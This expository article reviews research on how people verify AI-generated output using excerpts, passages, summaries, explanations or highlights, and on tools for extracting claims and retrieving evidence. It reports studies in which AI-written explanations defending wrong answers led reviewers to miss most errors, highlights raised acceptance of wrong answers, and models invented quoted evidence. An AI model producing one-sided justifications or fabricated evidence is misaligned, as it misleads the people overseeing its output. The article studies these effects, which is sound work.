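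The table gives the averages for the two versions without a search engine. "Confirmed" means the official assessors had also judged the article relevant.

| | Excerpt only | Full article on request |
|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 22.7 s | 56.8 s |
| Articles reported as relevant | 97.9 | 58.3 |
| Confirmed relevant articles found | 42.3 | 26.5 |
| Share of all relevant articles found | 27% | 20% |
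| Relevant articles shown by the system | 58.7 | 33.1 |
| Share of those that participants recognised | 72% | 80% |
| d′ | 0.94 | 1.10 |

People who saw only excerpts found 60% more confirmed articles in the hour than people with access to the full text, because they judged much faster and the system could show them many more relevant articles. They also missed more of the relevant articles they were shown, 28% compared with 20%.

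The break-even rule from the previous section applies here. Participants with excerpts took 0.40 times as long per judgement as those with full texts, and recognised 0.90 times as large a share of the relevant articles. Since 0.90 is well above 0.40, participants with excerpts would find many more relevant articles in the same time, as long as there were always more articles to judge.

The excerpts may not have made people less accurate. Across all four versions of the system, d′ was 1.01 with excerpts and 1.19 with full text, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). People with excerpts also got further into the collection, where the software had already shown them the obvious articles and the remaining ones were probably harder to judge. To allow for this, Zhang compared the same number of articles from each version, taking the first ones people reported. In the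 versions without a search engine, the official assessors had confirmed 52% of these early reports from people with excerpts and 53% from people with full text. Precision was therefore about the same, and the advantage of excerpts was that people judged more articles in the time they had.

The faster method also produced more false leads. About 56 of the 98 articles that an excerpt-only participant reported were unconfirmed, compared with 32 of 58 for people with full text. In a lawsuit, a senior lawyer would have to go through all of these. The number of false leads per confirmed article was similar, at 1.3 and 1.2, so the lawyer's work would grow roughly in line with the finds. (Some of the false leads may have been good ones, because Zhang counted every article that the official assessors had never looked at as irrelevant.)

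The criterion moved in the opposite direction from Rahbariasl's study. Zhang's participants were more willing to say "relevant" when they could open the full text (c = −0.27) than when they had only excerpts (c = −0.08). This may be because Zhang had told them to call an article relevant if any part of it was, and a full article has more parts. Rahbariasl's participants may have run out of time or patience before they reached the relevant part. We can't assume that shorter evidence makes people either more lenient or stricter.

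When participants could open the full article, they did so for 73% of their judgements. They typically looked at the excerpt for 12.5 seconds before clicking, about as long as they took to judge from the excerpt alone. After opening the article, they took 53 seconds to make the judgement. Excerpts therefore save little time when people can also open the full text. When asked which version they preferred, 48% of participants chose the one with full text and a search engine, and 16% chose excerpts only, although people found the most with that version.

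People who saw excerpts had fewer confirmed finds with the search engine (33.4) than without it (42.3). For people who had the full text, the search engine made little difference (27.8 with it, 26.5 without). Searching improved precision but took about a minute per judgement.

### Down to a single sentence

If a paragraph is enough to judge an article, one sentence may be too. Zhang and three colleagues tested this by simulation on 55 topics from four test collections. The same kind of learning software picked documents, and stored labels replaced the human judge. In one setting the simulated judge labelled the whole document, and in another it labelled only the sentence that the software ranked highest.

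The result depends on what counts as effort. Zhang and colleagues used a weighted mix of two measures:

effort = (1 − λ) × number of judgements + λ × number of sentences read

Effort counts only judgements when λ is 0 and only reading when λ is 1. They then compared how many relevant documents the software had shown the judge after a given amount of effort. In the table, that amount is twice the number of relevant documents in the collection, so a topic with 100 relevant documents gets 200 units.

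| How effort is counted | Relevant documents shown, judging sentences | Relevant documents shown, judging full documents |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements only (λ = 0) | 71% | 72% |
| Half and half (λ = 0.5) | 71% | 40% |
| Sentences read only (λ = 1) | 71% | 33% |

If reading takes no effort, sentences and full documents do equally well, so the software learns about as much from a judgement on one sentence as from a judgement on the whole document. If reading takes appreciable effort, sentences do far better. Their advantage was already significant at λ = 0.05, where judging an irrelevant document of 20 sentences takes 0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 units of effort, nearly as much as judging two single sentences.

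These numbers come from a simulated judge that reads a relevant document from the top to its first relevant sentence, and an irrelevant one to the end. Real judges skim, as Smucker and Clarke's reading speeds show, so full documents probably take them less time than the simulation estimates.

The simulated judge was also unrealistically accurate, because Zhang and colleagues labelled every sentence from an irrelevant document as irrelevant. A person can mistake such a sentence for a relevant one if it looks relevant by itself. The simulation also counts every relevant document that the software shows, whether or not a person would recognise it, and in Zhang's experiment people with excerpts failed to recognise more than a quarter of them. The simulation does show that software can find a usable sentence in nearly every relevant document.

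### How good are the official labels?

In all of these studies, a judgement is "right" if it matches the official label. But the official label is itself one person's judgement, and assessors often disagree.

Wang describes an exercise in which new assessors rejudged documents from earlier e-discovery evaluations. They agreed on only 66 of the 116 documents that the earlier assessors had called relevant, and on 98 of the 120 called irrelevant. In another study, two teams of professional legal reviewers rejudged 5,000 documents from a government investigation into a merger and agreed with each other on 70% of them. Wang's students matched the official labels about 75% of the time, roughly as often as professionals agree with each other.

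Some of this is honest disagreement about borderline documents, but much of it seems to be error. Grossman and Cormack examined legal documents on which assessors had disagreed with the person responsible for defining the topic, and concluded that most of the disagreements were due to mistakes. When Grossman, who was responsible for one of the topics, looked again at ten disputed documents, she changed her mind about five.

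Rahbariasl describes work by Scholer and colleagues, who found that assessors sometimes gave different labels to copies of the same document, and did so more often when they had judged many other documents in between. Assessors also tended to repeat the verdict they had just given. A reviewer who checks 40 claims in a row might likewise accept a wrong claim because the previous six were correct.

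For comparing search systems, noisy labels do surprisingly little damage. Lesk and Salton found in 1968 that two groups of assessors agreed only 30% of the time, yet their labels put the systems in the same order. Noise is a bigger problem when the aim is to score people. Suppose a share e of the official labels is wrong, at random, and a judge's true accuracy is A. The judge's measured accuracy is then

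A × (1 − e) + (1 − A) × e

The first part counts correct judgements scored against correct labels. The second counts wrong judgements that match wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%. A display that raises true accuracy from 80% to 90% raises measured accuracy from 74% to 82%, so a ten-point gain is measured as eight points. With 20% wrong labels, it would be measured as six. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because wrong labels shrink real differences and make them harder to detect.

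The formula doesn't cover label errors that favour one display, which could have occurred in Rahbariasl's study. If an official label was wrong, the software that had learned from the labels may have picked an excerpt that supported the same wrong answer, and participants who followed the excerpt would have scored a point.

Researchers also use large language models to produce relevance labels. In late 2025, one group compared models' labels for full documents with their labels for summaries of different lengths. The comparison helps researchers decide how much text to give a model, but people may need a different amount.

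### From relevant to correct

The finding about time is the easiest to apply to checking AI output. In every comparison that used human judges, they judged short texts faster than full ones, by 29% under Rahbariasl's deadlines and by about 60% in Zhang's and Sanderson's studies. But an engineer who opened the full source as often as Zhang's participants did would lose much of that saving.

Judging relevance is different from judging accuracy. Under the rule Zhang's participants followed, one relevant paragraph makes the whole article relevant, whatever else the article contains. But a claim can be wrong even when a passage supports it, as in the lead pipe example. Excerpts are therefore unusually well suited to relevance judgements, and they would probably perform worse in a search for errors than the results on relevance suggest.

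Relevance judges also don't always need to understand a document to judge it correctly. Wang's students found one of the four Enron topics, about a type of accounting transaction, the easiest because its instructions listed key terms. They judged many of the documents correctly but did not feel they fully understood them. Matching key terms wouldn't be enough for the engineer.

Finally, Zhang's participants could never run out of articles, while the engineer has only 40 claims to check. Suppose 4 of them are wrong. If she recognised wrong claims at the rates at which Zhang's participants recognised relevant articles, and spent as long on each claim as they did on each article, she would miss an average of 1.1 wrong claims with excerpts and 0.8 with access to the full text. Using excerpts would save her about 23 minutes.

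## Turning a long AI output into claims with matched passages

The participants in the search experiments received ready-made topics, but the engineer has a 4,000-word report. Before passages can save her time, somebody has to turn the report into 40 claims and find the text that bears on each one. Software can do this in steps, though each step can lose something she needs. It splits the report into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, searches the sources, ranks the passages and displays the best few.

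Suppose the report contains this paragraph:

> In 2022, crews in a nearby town replaced the lead pipes of 200 houses. Replacing the lead pipe cut lead in tap water by 40% within six months. They also gave the residents filters, and complaints fell. Faster replacement is the best use of the city's money.

### Splitting the text into claims

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, present Claimify, a tool that extracts claims with a language model. It takes one sentence at a time, along with some of the text around it, and removes whatever nobody could check against evidence, such as opinions. Then it looks for ambiguity. "They" in the third sentence could mean the crews or the houses, but readers would agree on the crews, so the tool fills that in. If readers would probably not agree, it drops the whole sentence, including any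 parts that are clear. What remains, it breaks into separate claims. A tool like this might turn the paragraph into four:

1. In 2022, crews in a nearby town replaced the lead pipes of 200 houses.
2. Replacing the lead pipe cut lead in tap water by 40% within six months.
3. The crews gave the residents filters.
4. Complaints fell.

The paragraph's last sentence, which the council will vote on, produces no claim because "best use of the city's money" is a matter of judgement. Dropping ambiguous sentences is also a questionable choice for a reviewer, because a sentence nobody can understand is a fault in the report that she ought to see.

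Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extraction tools on long answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They had a language model break each sentence into small elements, mark the checkable ones and decide which of them the extracted claims covered.

| Tool | Claims | Checkable elements covered | Uncheckable elements kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 56% | 97% |
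| Claimify | 12,406 | 88% | 89% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 87% | 26% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 92% | 20% |

VeriScore excludes nearly all the opinions but also misses almost half of what the engineer should check. DnD covers the most but produces more than twice as many claims as Claimify. If Claimify produced 40 claims, DnD would produce about 89. At a fixed 30 seconds per verdict, the extra claims would add about 25 minutes, not counting the time she spends reading the sources.

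Even Claimify missed 12% of the checkable elements. At that rate, about five claims' worth of the report would be missing from the engineer's list, and she couldn't tell from the list alone. Showing the report beside the list, with the unused text in another colour, would at least let her see the gaps.

Splitting a claim into smaller claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that a claim about plastic bag bans in two states can be split until one of the smaller claims is "California exists." They also cite several studies in which finer splitting did not consistently improve automated fact-checking.

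### Making each claim stand alone

The 40% claim loses its reference to the nearby town when it is taken out of its paragraph. Software might then match it with a study from another city where lead fell by 15%, and the engineer would reject a claim that is correct for the town. Decontextualising a claim means adding the context it needs to keep its original meaning. Claimify puts these additions in brackets: "Replacing the lead pipe cut lead in tap water by 40% within six months [in 200 houses in a nearby town]." The brackets show a reviewer which words are the software's guess and may be wrong.

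People disagree about whether a claim has enough context when they just look at it, so Metropolitansky and Larson test whether adding context changes the verdict on the claim. They take an extracted claim and write a second version with as much context as possible. They then search the web separately for each version, and a language model decides whether the results support it. If the two verdicts differ, they treat the missing context as important.

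The verdicts differed for about 12% of Claimify's claims. For another 7 to 8%, both versions had support, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. For example, a search for "Miller has been described as an architect" could return a passage about a man who designs buildings, when the original sentence was about the architect of an immigration policy. This may be the worse error, because the reviewer sees a passage that fits the claim and has no reason to doubt it.

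Passages lose their context as well. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, worked with 13,106 articles by the fact-checking website PolitiFact. They had language models rewrite sentences of evidence so that each made sense alone, for instance by replacing "he" with a name. This made the evidence easier to find. Mean reciprocal rank improved by up to 30% over the original sentences. (This score is 1 if the right result comes first, ½ if it comes second, ⅓ if it comes third, and so on, averaged over all searches.)

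But a rewritten sentence is no longer what the source says, so the engineer should see the original even if the software searches the rewritten text. Language models also don't always copy sentences faithfully. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, in *Can LLMs Extract Human-like Fine-grained Evidence for Evidence-based Fact-checking?*, asked 16 models to copy out the parts of a text that supported a claim. Between 4% and 62% of the outputs were invalid, depending on the model, often because the words did not appear in the text. These were open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, avoid this problem simply, by numbering every sentence in the source and having the model return only the numbers. The software then looks up those sentences, so the model can't invent one, though it can still pick the wrong one.

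### Ranking passages with BM25

The ten studies contain 100,000 words, or 1,000 passages of 100 words. To find the ones that bear on a claim, many search systems use BM25, a formula that Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in London in the 1990s. It scores a passage by the words it shares with the query:

score = sum over query words of w × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

w = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

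Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average passage length. The weight w is calculated from N, the number of passages, and n, the number that contain the word, and is high for rare words. The setting k, often 1.2, controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score. The setting b, often 0.75, controls the length correction that Clarke's experiments varied.

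This example uses a query of only three words from the claim, "lead", "40%" and "months", to keep the arithmetic short. Of the 1,000 passages, 600 contain "lead", 5 contain "40%" and 50 contain "months", so the words' weights are 0.51, 5.20 and 2.99. Every passage has the average length, so the length correction has no effect. A word that occurs once in a passage adds its weight to the passage's score, and a word that occurs three times adds 1.57 times its weight.

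| Passage (in short) | "lead" | "40%" | "months" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead fell by 40% within six months where crews replaced the whole pipe | 3 times | once | once | 9.0 |
| 40% of households left the trial within six months | – | once | once | 8.2 |
| Lead did not fall within six months after partial replacement | 3 times | – | once | 3.8 |

The passage about households leaving the trial is irrelevant to the claim, yet it scores more than twice as high as the one showing that the claim is too broad. If the display showed only two passages, the engineer would see one that seems to confirm the claim and one that is useless.

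Newer systems also compare meanings. A model turns the claim and each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This would probably move the passage about households down the ranking, but it might not move the one about partial replacement to the top, because the passage closest in meaning to the claim is still the one that agrees with it.

### Queries that resemble the answer

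A query built from the AI's answer repeats any mistakes in that answer. If the AI wrote 40% but the true figure were 14%, a search for "40%" would score passages higher for mentioning 40%, and the passage with the correct figure would gain nothing for containing it.

People search in the same way. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, watched five students check a chatbot's answers about food and health against tables of retrieved facts. The students tended to read the answer first and then look for its terms in the tables, and some stopped after a few matches. Yet good evidence often uses other words. When Jarolím and colleagues treated only the words that a text shared with the claim as evidence, they missed most of what human annotators had highlighted. (The texts were in Czech and Slovak, where words change their endings a lot, so exact matching does worse than it would in English.)

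One response is to search for counter-evidence, using queries that describe what would make the claim false. For the 40% claim, the query might be "lead partial". If ten passages contain "partial" and the third passage in the table uses it twice, that passage now scores 7.1. The passage about whole-pipe replacement scores 0.8, and the one about households leaving scores 0. But a person or model must first identify partial replacement as a possibility. A simpler option is to leave the number out of the query, so that passages with other figures can also rank highly.

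VeriTrail instead has a language model read through the source text and pick every sentence that strongly implies the claim is true or false. This doesn't depend on guessing the right words, but it takes much more computing. Contrary passages also take the reviewer time to read, and seeing them beside every claim might make her more willing to reject correct claims.

### Finding the right passage, and how many to show

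*Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a tool for peer reviewers, who rarely have time to check whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. RefVerifier finds the sentences with citations in a manuscript, downloads the cited papers, locates evidence and suggests a verdict. In one mode, it ranks groups of three to five sentences by BM25 and by meaning, merges the two rankings and has a slower model reorder the best candidates. In its standard mode, a single language model reads the whole cited paper and picks the evidence. The whole process took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript.

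On eight manuscripts, the tool found evidence with a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.53. The recall figure is probably too high. The one person who marked the evidence started from the tool's suggestions and added missing passages, so any passage that both overlooked did not count as a miss. The precision figure may be too low, because some of the passages counted as errors were relevant but not the strongest evidence.

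Tests with independently marked evidence gave a wider range. The right passage was among the top three for 98% of claims when the source was an abstract, but for 68% when it was a full paper. The engineer's sources are full papers, so at that rate about 13 of her 40 claims would come without the right passage.

If the passage that supports a correct claim is missing, she may reject the claim or spend ten minutes looking for support, and if the passage that contradicts a wrong claim is missing, she may accept it. RefVerifier's verdicts give some idea of how much accuracy is lost when search picks the passages. Its model gave the right verdict on 73 of 100 citations with passages that people had picked, and on 64 with the top three passages from the tool's search.

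The tool must also obtain the source. Mocan and colleagues could download the full text of only 58% of 992 references, and only 35% of those in biomedicine. Users reported that RefVerifier retrieved only the free opening pages of some paywalled papers and then labelled the claims "not supported".

Showing ten passages per claim instead of three would include the right one much more often, but reading them would take too long. In *LongEval*, an older study of how people judge long summaries, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) marked the sentences in short stories that best supported 125 pieces of summary text. BM25 had the right sentence among its top three in 38% of cases and among its top ten in 56%. The best of the eight methods they tried reached 61% and 77%. At 240 words a minute, the engineer would need 250 seconds to read ten passages for one claim. For 40 claims that is 167 minutes,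 longer than the 125 minutes she would need to read the methods and results of all ten studies.

Sometimes a claim needs more than one passage to support it. One page of a study may give the lead level before the work and another the level six months later, and a reader needs both to confirm a drop of 40%. A claim may also have several equally good passages. When Jarolím and colleagues asked two people to highlight the smallest part of a text that supported a claim, the two selections scored only 48 for overlap, where 100 means identical.

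VeriTrail shows how the decision to stop searching affects the verdicts. It checks text that an AI system wrote in several rounds, such as a summary of summaries, by tracing each claim back through the intermediate texts to the original source. A missed passage can produce a wrong "not fully supported" verdict, so the user can set how many of these in a row end the search. On answers about news stories, Metropolitansky and Larson got these results:

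| Search stops after | Unsupported claims flagged | Supported claims flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One negative verdict | 90% | 24% | 2.0 |
| Three in a row | 56% | 3% | 2.0 |

Searching longer made the software much less likely to flag a claim, but its sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones, was the same when calculated here from the two rates. On book summaries, longer searching raised d′ from about 2.0 to 2.3.

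### Opening the surrounding text

*What Makes a Good Answer?* (Lin, Quan and colleagues, 2003) tested how much context people want around an answer. The 32 participants, students with a computing background, used a system that answered factual questions from an encyclopedia. It could show the answer alone or with its sentence, its paragraph or the full document. Most participants preferred the paragraph, and the answer alone was the least popular. A sentence often added little, since "he was born on March 14, 1879" does not tell the reader who "he" is.

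In one part of the study, participants saw the bare answer and could ask for more text before accepting or rejecting it. They asked for less when the source was labeled trusted than when it was labeled biased or unknown. They accepted nearly 98% of answers with the trusted label and about 90% of the others. All the answers were correct and the texts did not depend on the label, so the label alone caused the additional false rejections. Because there were no wrong answers, the study can't show whether more context helps people catch errors.

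In another part of the study, participants answered several related questions about one topic. With full documents, they asked the system less than half as many questions as with bare answers, because they found other answers in the surrounding text, but they took about as long in total. The engineer could benefit similarly by checking her claims source by source.

These results favour showing each passage as one paragraph, with the key sentence highlighted and a button that opens the full source at that point. RefVerifier has such a button, and it works well for gaps that the engineer notices, such as an unexplained "they". But the paragraph about whole-pipe replacement looks complete, so she has no reason to open the source.

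The people who judged summaries for Krishna and colleagues had a similar complaint about highlighted evidence. Nearly all said they had to read the whole source anyway, and the highlights did not change their accuracy. Highlights worked best when the summary was correct and close to the source's wording. When the summary was wrong, there was often nothing suitable to highlight, and people had to search the document to be sure.

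### Do smaller output units make reviewers agree?

The engineer now has claims and passages on her screen, and she gives 40 verdicts instead of one. Krishna and colleagues tested whether judging smaller units makes ratings more consistent. Three people rated how faithful each of 120 long summaries was to its source. In one version, they scored the whole summary. In the other, they marked each clause or short sentence as faithful or not, and the score was the share marked faithful. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between raters was 14.0 points when they scored whole summaries and 7.8 when they marked the smaller units.

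Some of this improvement comes from averaging. A score that averages many judgements varies less than a single judgement because random errors cancel out. If the errors are independent, averaging 16 judgements cuts the random spread to a quarter. So the raters may have agreed more about the overall score without being any better at spotting a particular error.

Krishna and colleagues also found that judging half of the units produced a similar ranking of the summaries to judging all of them. That is useful for comparing AI systems, but less useful for the engineer, because checking a random half of her claims will, on average, leave half of the wrong ones unchecked.

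*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to medical answers. Six physicians judged 300 answers to patients' questions, each written by a doctor or one of two AI models. They judged some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, with up to six sentences per answer. The table shows their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The ranges come from two ways of scoring the sentences.

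| Question | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Is it relevant to the patient's question? | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

Rating smaller units increased the physicians' agreement on correctness, which they can often judge from one sentence, but reduced it on relevance, which depends on how the sentence fits into the answer. The gain on correctness calls for some caution because the physicians rated nearly every sentence correct, and raters who approve almost everything are bound to agree.

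Physicians took 460 seconds per answer to judge six sentences and 239 seconds to judge the whole answer. Bologna and colleagues estimate that judging three sentences would take about as long as judging the whole answer and give similar agreement. The physicians were no more confident when judging sentences, and they found the task harder but less frustrating.

The ratings also changed. The doctors' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when rated whole, but 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the physicians marked down the whole answers for being short. But a short answer can leave out something important, in which case the lower score might be fairer.

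### Errors that belong to no single claim

The physicians' low agreement about risks points to a problem with matching claims to passages. A reviewer can notice a missing risk only by thinking of what the answer should have contained. The lead pipe report might never mention that some houses got only a partial replacement. All 40 claims could then be true and the report still misleading, but the engineer would never get a passage about the partial replacements because no claim mentions them. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying checklists of risks. Software could also extract the main findings of each source and look for them in the report.

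Checking claims one at a time can also miss errors in how they relate. In the example paragraph, the crews replaced the pipes and handed out filters. Each claim is true by itself, but if residents used the filters, part of the 40% drop may have come from them. Or one section of the report might put the drop at 40% and another at 25%, each with a citation that supports it. Someone reading from start to finish could notice the conflict, but someone who checks the two claims at different times probably won't.

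Comparing every claim with every other is too much work for a person. Forty claims make 780 pairs, which would take six and a half hours to check at 30 seconds each. Software could group the claims that concern the same quantity, so the engineer sees "40%" and "25%" next to each other.

### From overview to detail

VArify tries to give reviewers an overview of the evidence while letting them check individual pieces of it. Lee and colleagues built it for food scientists who ask questions of a chatbot that draws on FoodAtlas, a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases. Software extracted most of these links from scientific papers. VArify shows a short summary of the retrieved evidence before it reveals the chatbot's answer. A map beside the summary sorts the evidence into broad groups, such as types of food. Users can open a group to see individual links, and open a link to read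 the sentence it came from. They can also correct the system's searches and have it answer again.

Six food-science researchers tried VArify. One doubted a link indicating that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow pigment in turmeric. The source described an experiment in which someone had injected curcumin into blueberries. The same researcher wondered why so few foods had links to heart disease, and found that the system had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. Both discoveries depended on the researcher knowing the subject well enough to be suspicious. If a fact is missing from the retrieved evidence and the user doesn't know it either, VArify doesn't show that it is missing.

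A language model writes the overview's summary and may leave out or distort something, so a user who trusts it may look in the wrong places. One participant found it confusing to get the summary before the answer, and two sometimes overlooked the box they had to tick to see the answer.

Lee and colleagues did not measure time or workload and had no comparison group, so they leave open whether this design reduces the effort of checking or only shifts it. The user reads less source text but spends time opening groups, inspecting searches and correcting them. For the engineer, the passages saved 75 minutes over 40 claims, or a little under two minutes per claim. If she spends longer than that repairing claims, correcting searches and opening the surrounding text, she would be faster with the 3,000-word sources.

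## Checking AI answers with passages, summaries, highlights and explanations

Passages serve the engineer poorly if she catches fewer errors with them than with the full studies. Researchers can test this by giving people AI answers, some of them wrong, and varying what appears beside each answer. In the experiment closest to her job, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at Australia's national science agency compared full articles with passages and with AI-written explanations.

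### The full article, three passages or an explanation

An AI system read three news articles about saving threatened animals and filled in five fields for each: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Then 162 members of the public judged each of the 15 answers correct or incorrect. The system's original answers were all correct, so Irons and colleagues had it write plausible wrong ones too. About 30% of the answers that participants saw were wrong. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct location was Scotland and the wrong one was Alberta, Canada.

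The participants worked in three groups of 54. The first group had a searchable PDF of the full article. The second had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to BM25, the word-matching formula from the previous section. The third had a language model's explanation of the answer. The second and third groups could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
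|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers flagged (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers flagged (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| d′ (derived) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| c (derived) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

People with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were correct. Explanations still look like the best choice on accuracy and time, because the differences in accuracy were not significant and people with explanations took little more than half the time.

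The averages for accuracy and acceptance are enough to work out the error rates in the table. Call the share of wrong answers that people flagged D, and the share of correct answers that they flagged F. With 30% of the answers wrong,

accuracy = 0.7 × (1 − F) + 0.3 × D

acceptance = 0.7 × (1 − F) + 0.3 × (1 − D)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes F and leaves

D = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

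For the full article, D is 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715) / 0.6, or about 74%, and F then comes out at about 9%.

The derived rates are consistent with the tests that Irons and colleagues ran on the wrong answers alone. People with explanations did far worse on these answers than people with the full article or with passages (p < 0.001 for both). The test statistics also suggest that the difference between passages (81%) and the full article (74%) could be due to chance.

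The display seems to have changed how readily people flagged answers (the response criterion, c) much more than how well they told right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity, d′). Sensitivity was nearly the same for all three displays, but people with passages were about neutral on flagging an answer, people with the full article were a little reluctant, and people with explanations were very reluctant.

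For the explanations, though, the d′ of 1.8 may mostly reflect what the model wrote rather than the participants' own ability. The model was prompted to justify every answer, right or wrong, but for some wrong answers it generated explanations of why they were wrong instead. A participant who simply followed the explanations would have flagged those answers and almost no correct ones, which is the pattern in the table.

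The instructions made this worse. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they got a one-sided defence of the answer. A model instructed to look for errors would probably have misled them less, so the 40% shouldn't be taken as typical of AI explanations.

Participants didn't notice that they were missing more errors. Confidence averaged 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. Trust in the AI that wrote the answers was 5.4 out of 7 with explanations, 4.3 with passages and 4.1 with the full article, although the answers were equally unreliable in all three groups. Participants who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers (r = 0.57).

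### Errors caught per hour

With passages, people flagged 9% more of the wrong answers than with the full article, and took 28% less time, which puts passages well above the threshold set by the break-even rule. With explanations, they flagged about 55% as many wrong answers in about 55% of the time, so explanations only break even. A reviewer with an unlimited supply of answers at the same error rate would catch about 17 errors an hour with the full article, 26 with passages and 17 with explanations.

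These hourly figures are rough because Irons and colleagues timed only the correct judgements. The figures also leave out the time spent following up flags. If each flag takes five minutes, as in the earlier example, the numbers drop to 6.1 errors an hour with the full article, 6.3 with passages and 6.6 with explanations. Passages lose nearly all their advantage over the full article because almost a third of the flags people raised with them were false alarms. Explanations come out slightly ahead because nine out of ten flags raised with them were right, even though people missed most of the errors.

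At these rates, the engineer would miss about 1.1 of the 4 wrong claims in her report with full texts, 0.8 with passages and 2.4 with explanations. She would also wrongly flag about 3.3 correct claims with full texts, 5.7 with passages and 0.7 with explanations. With passages, she would miss the fewest errors but do the most needless follow-up work.

Her sources are much longer than news articles, so passages would probably save her more than the 28% they saved in this study. She also has more at stake than the participants, who were paid $12 an hour and had no further use for the answers. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which a participant had opened too little of the evidence, so the results describe people who look at the evidence they are given.

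### Answers that combine several parts of a text

The kind of answer also mattered. Irons and colleagues split the five fields into simple ones, such as the location, and synthesised ones, which were lists or summaries. The information for a synthesised field, such as the threats to an animal, might be spread over the whole article.

On simple answers, the three groups did not differ detectably in accuracy. On synthesised answers, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than people given explanations. They were also more accurate than people given passages, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08 after correction for multiple comparisons).

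People given passages accepted significantly fewer of the synthesised answers than people given the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that participants preferred to reject an answer when the passages didn't fully support it. This is sensible if a rejection only means another look at the source, but it leads people to reject many correct answers when three paragraphs can't contain all the support for them. People given explanations, by contrast, accepted more of the synthesised answers, perhaps because checking them was hard work.

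This analysis was exploratory and used nine synthesised answers across three articles. The engineer's 40% claim is more like these answers than like "Scotland", because she has to combine the result for whole pipes with the one for partial replacements.

### Summaries of web pages

A summary also shortens the evidence, but a model rewrites the source instead of quoting it. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), Roitero, Wright and colleagues compared summaries by a small AI model with full web pages. Two groups of 100 people, one using summaries and the other using full pages, rated 120 public statements that the website PolitiFact had already checked. They used PolitiFact's six-level scale, from "Pants on Fire" to "True". For each statement, participants saw a list of search results and could click on a result to open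 the page or its summary, depending on their group.

In both groups, participants chose the same level as PolitiFact's experts 31% of the time, compared with about 17% for random choices. The average rating was 1.27 levels off with full pages and 1.30 with summaries, not a detectable difference.

A six-level scale makes it hard to see what kind of mistakes people made, but Roitero and colleagues published the full counts, so the three lower levels can be grouped as "false" and the three upper ones as "true". With this grouping, people who saw full pages flagged 59% of the false statements and 20% of the true ones as false. People who saw summaries flagged 62% and 22%. Sensitivity was 1.1 in both groups, and the criterion was nearly the same.

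The time savings were modest. A batch of 600 judgements took 23.7 hours with full pages and 20.5 hours with summaries, or 142 and 123 seconds each. People with summaries could therefore make about 15% more judgements in the same time. (The paper's conclusion puts the gain at nearly double, which its own figures contradict.)

The difference may be small partly because participants read so few pages or summaries. In about 85% of cases, they opened just one result per statement, although at least ten web pages were available. Everyone also saw the same titles and snippets in the list of results, so the experiment mostly compared reading one page with reading one summary. Participants presumably also spent much of their time reading the statement and answering the questions.

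People given summaries agreed with each other significantly more than people given full pages did, but they agreed no more with the experts. This may be because a summary leaves out the same details for everyone. If the department gave three engineers the same summary of a pipe study, and it left out the partial replacements, all three might approve the 40% claim, and their agreement would make the claim seem more reliable.

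### Highlights

Highlighting marks the important parts of a text without shortening it. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had language models mark the key facts in a question and the places in their answer that used those facts. They then collected 60 correct and 60 wrong answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and made a copy of each with only the highlights removed. Each of the 63 students judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes per answer.

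| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 62.4 s | 47.3 s |
| Correct answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers flagged | 72% | 55% |
| d′ (derived) | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| c (derived) | 0.11 | 0.45 |

With highlights, students were about a quarter faster and more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers. Their accuracy rose six percentage points on correct answers but fell 17 on wrong ones. Their criterion clearly shifted toward acceptance, and their sensitivity may also have dropped. The highlights had no net benefit under the break-even rule, because detection rate and time both fell to 0.76 of their values without highlights. Students with highlights would therefore catch the same number of errors per hour but miss many more of the errors in the answers they checked.

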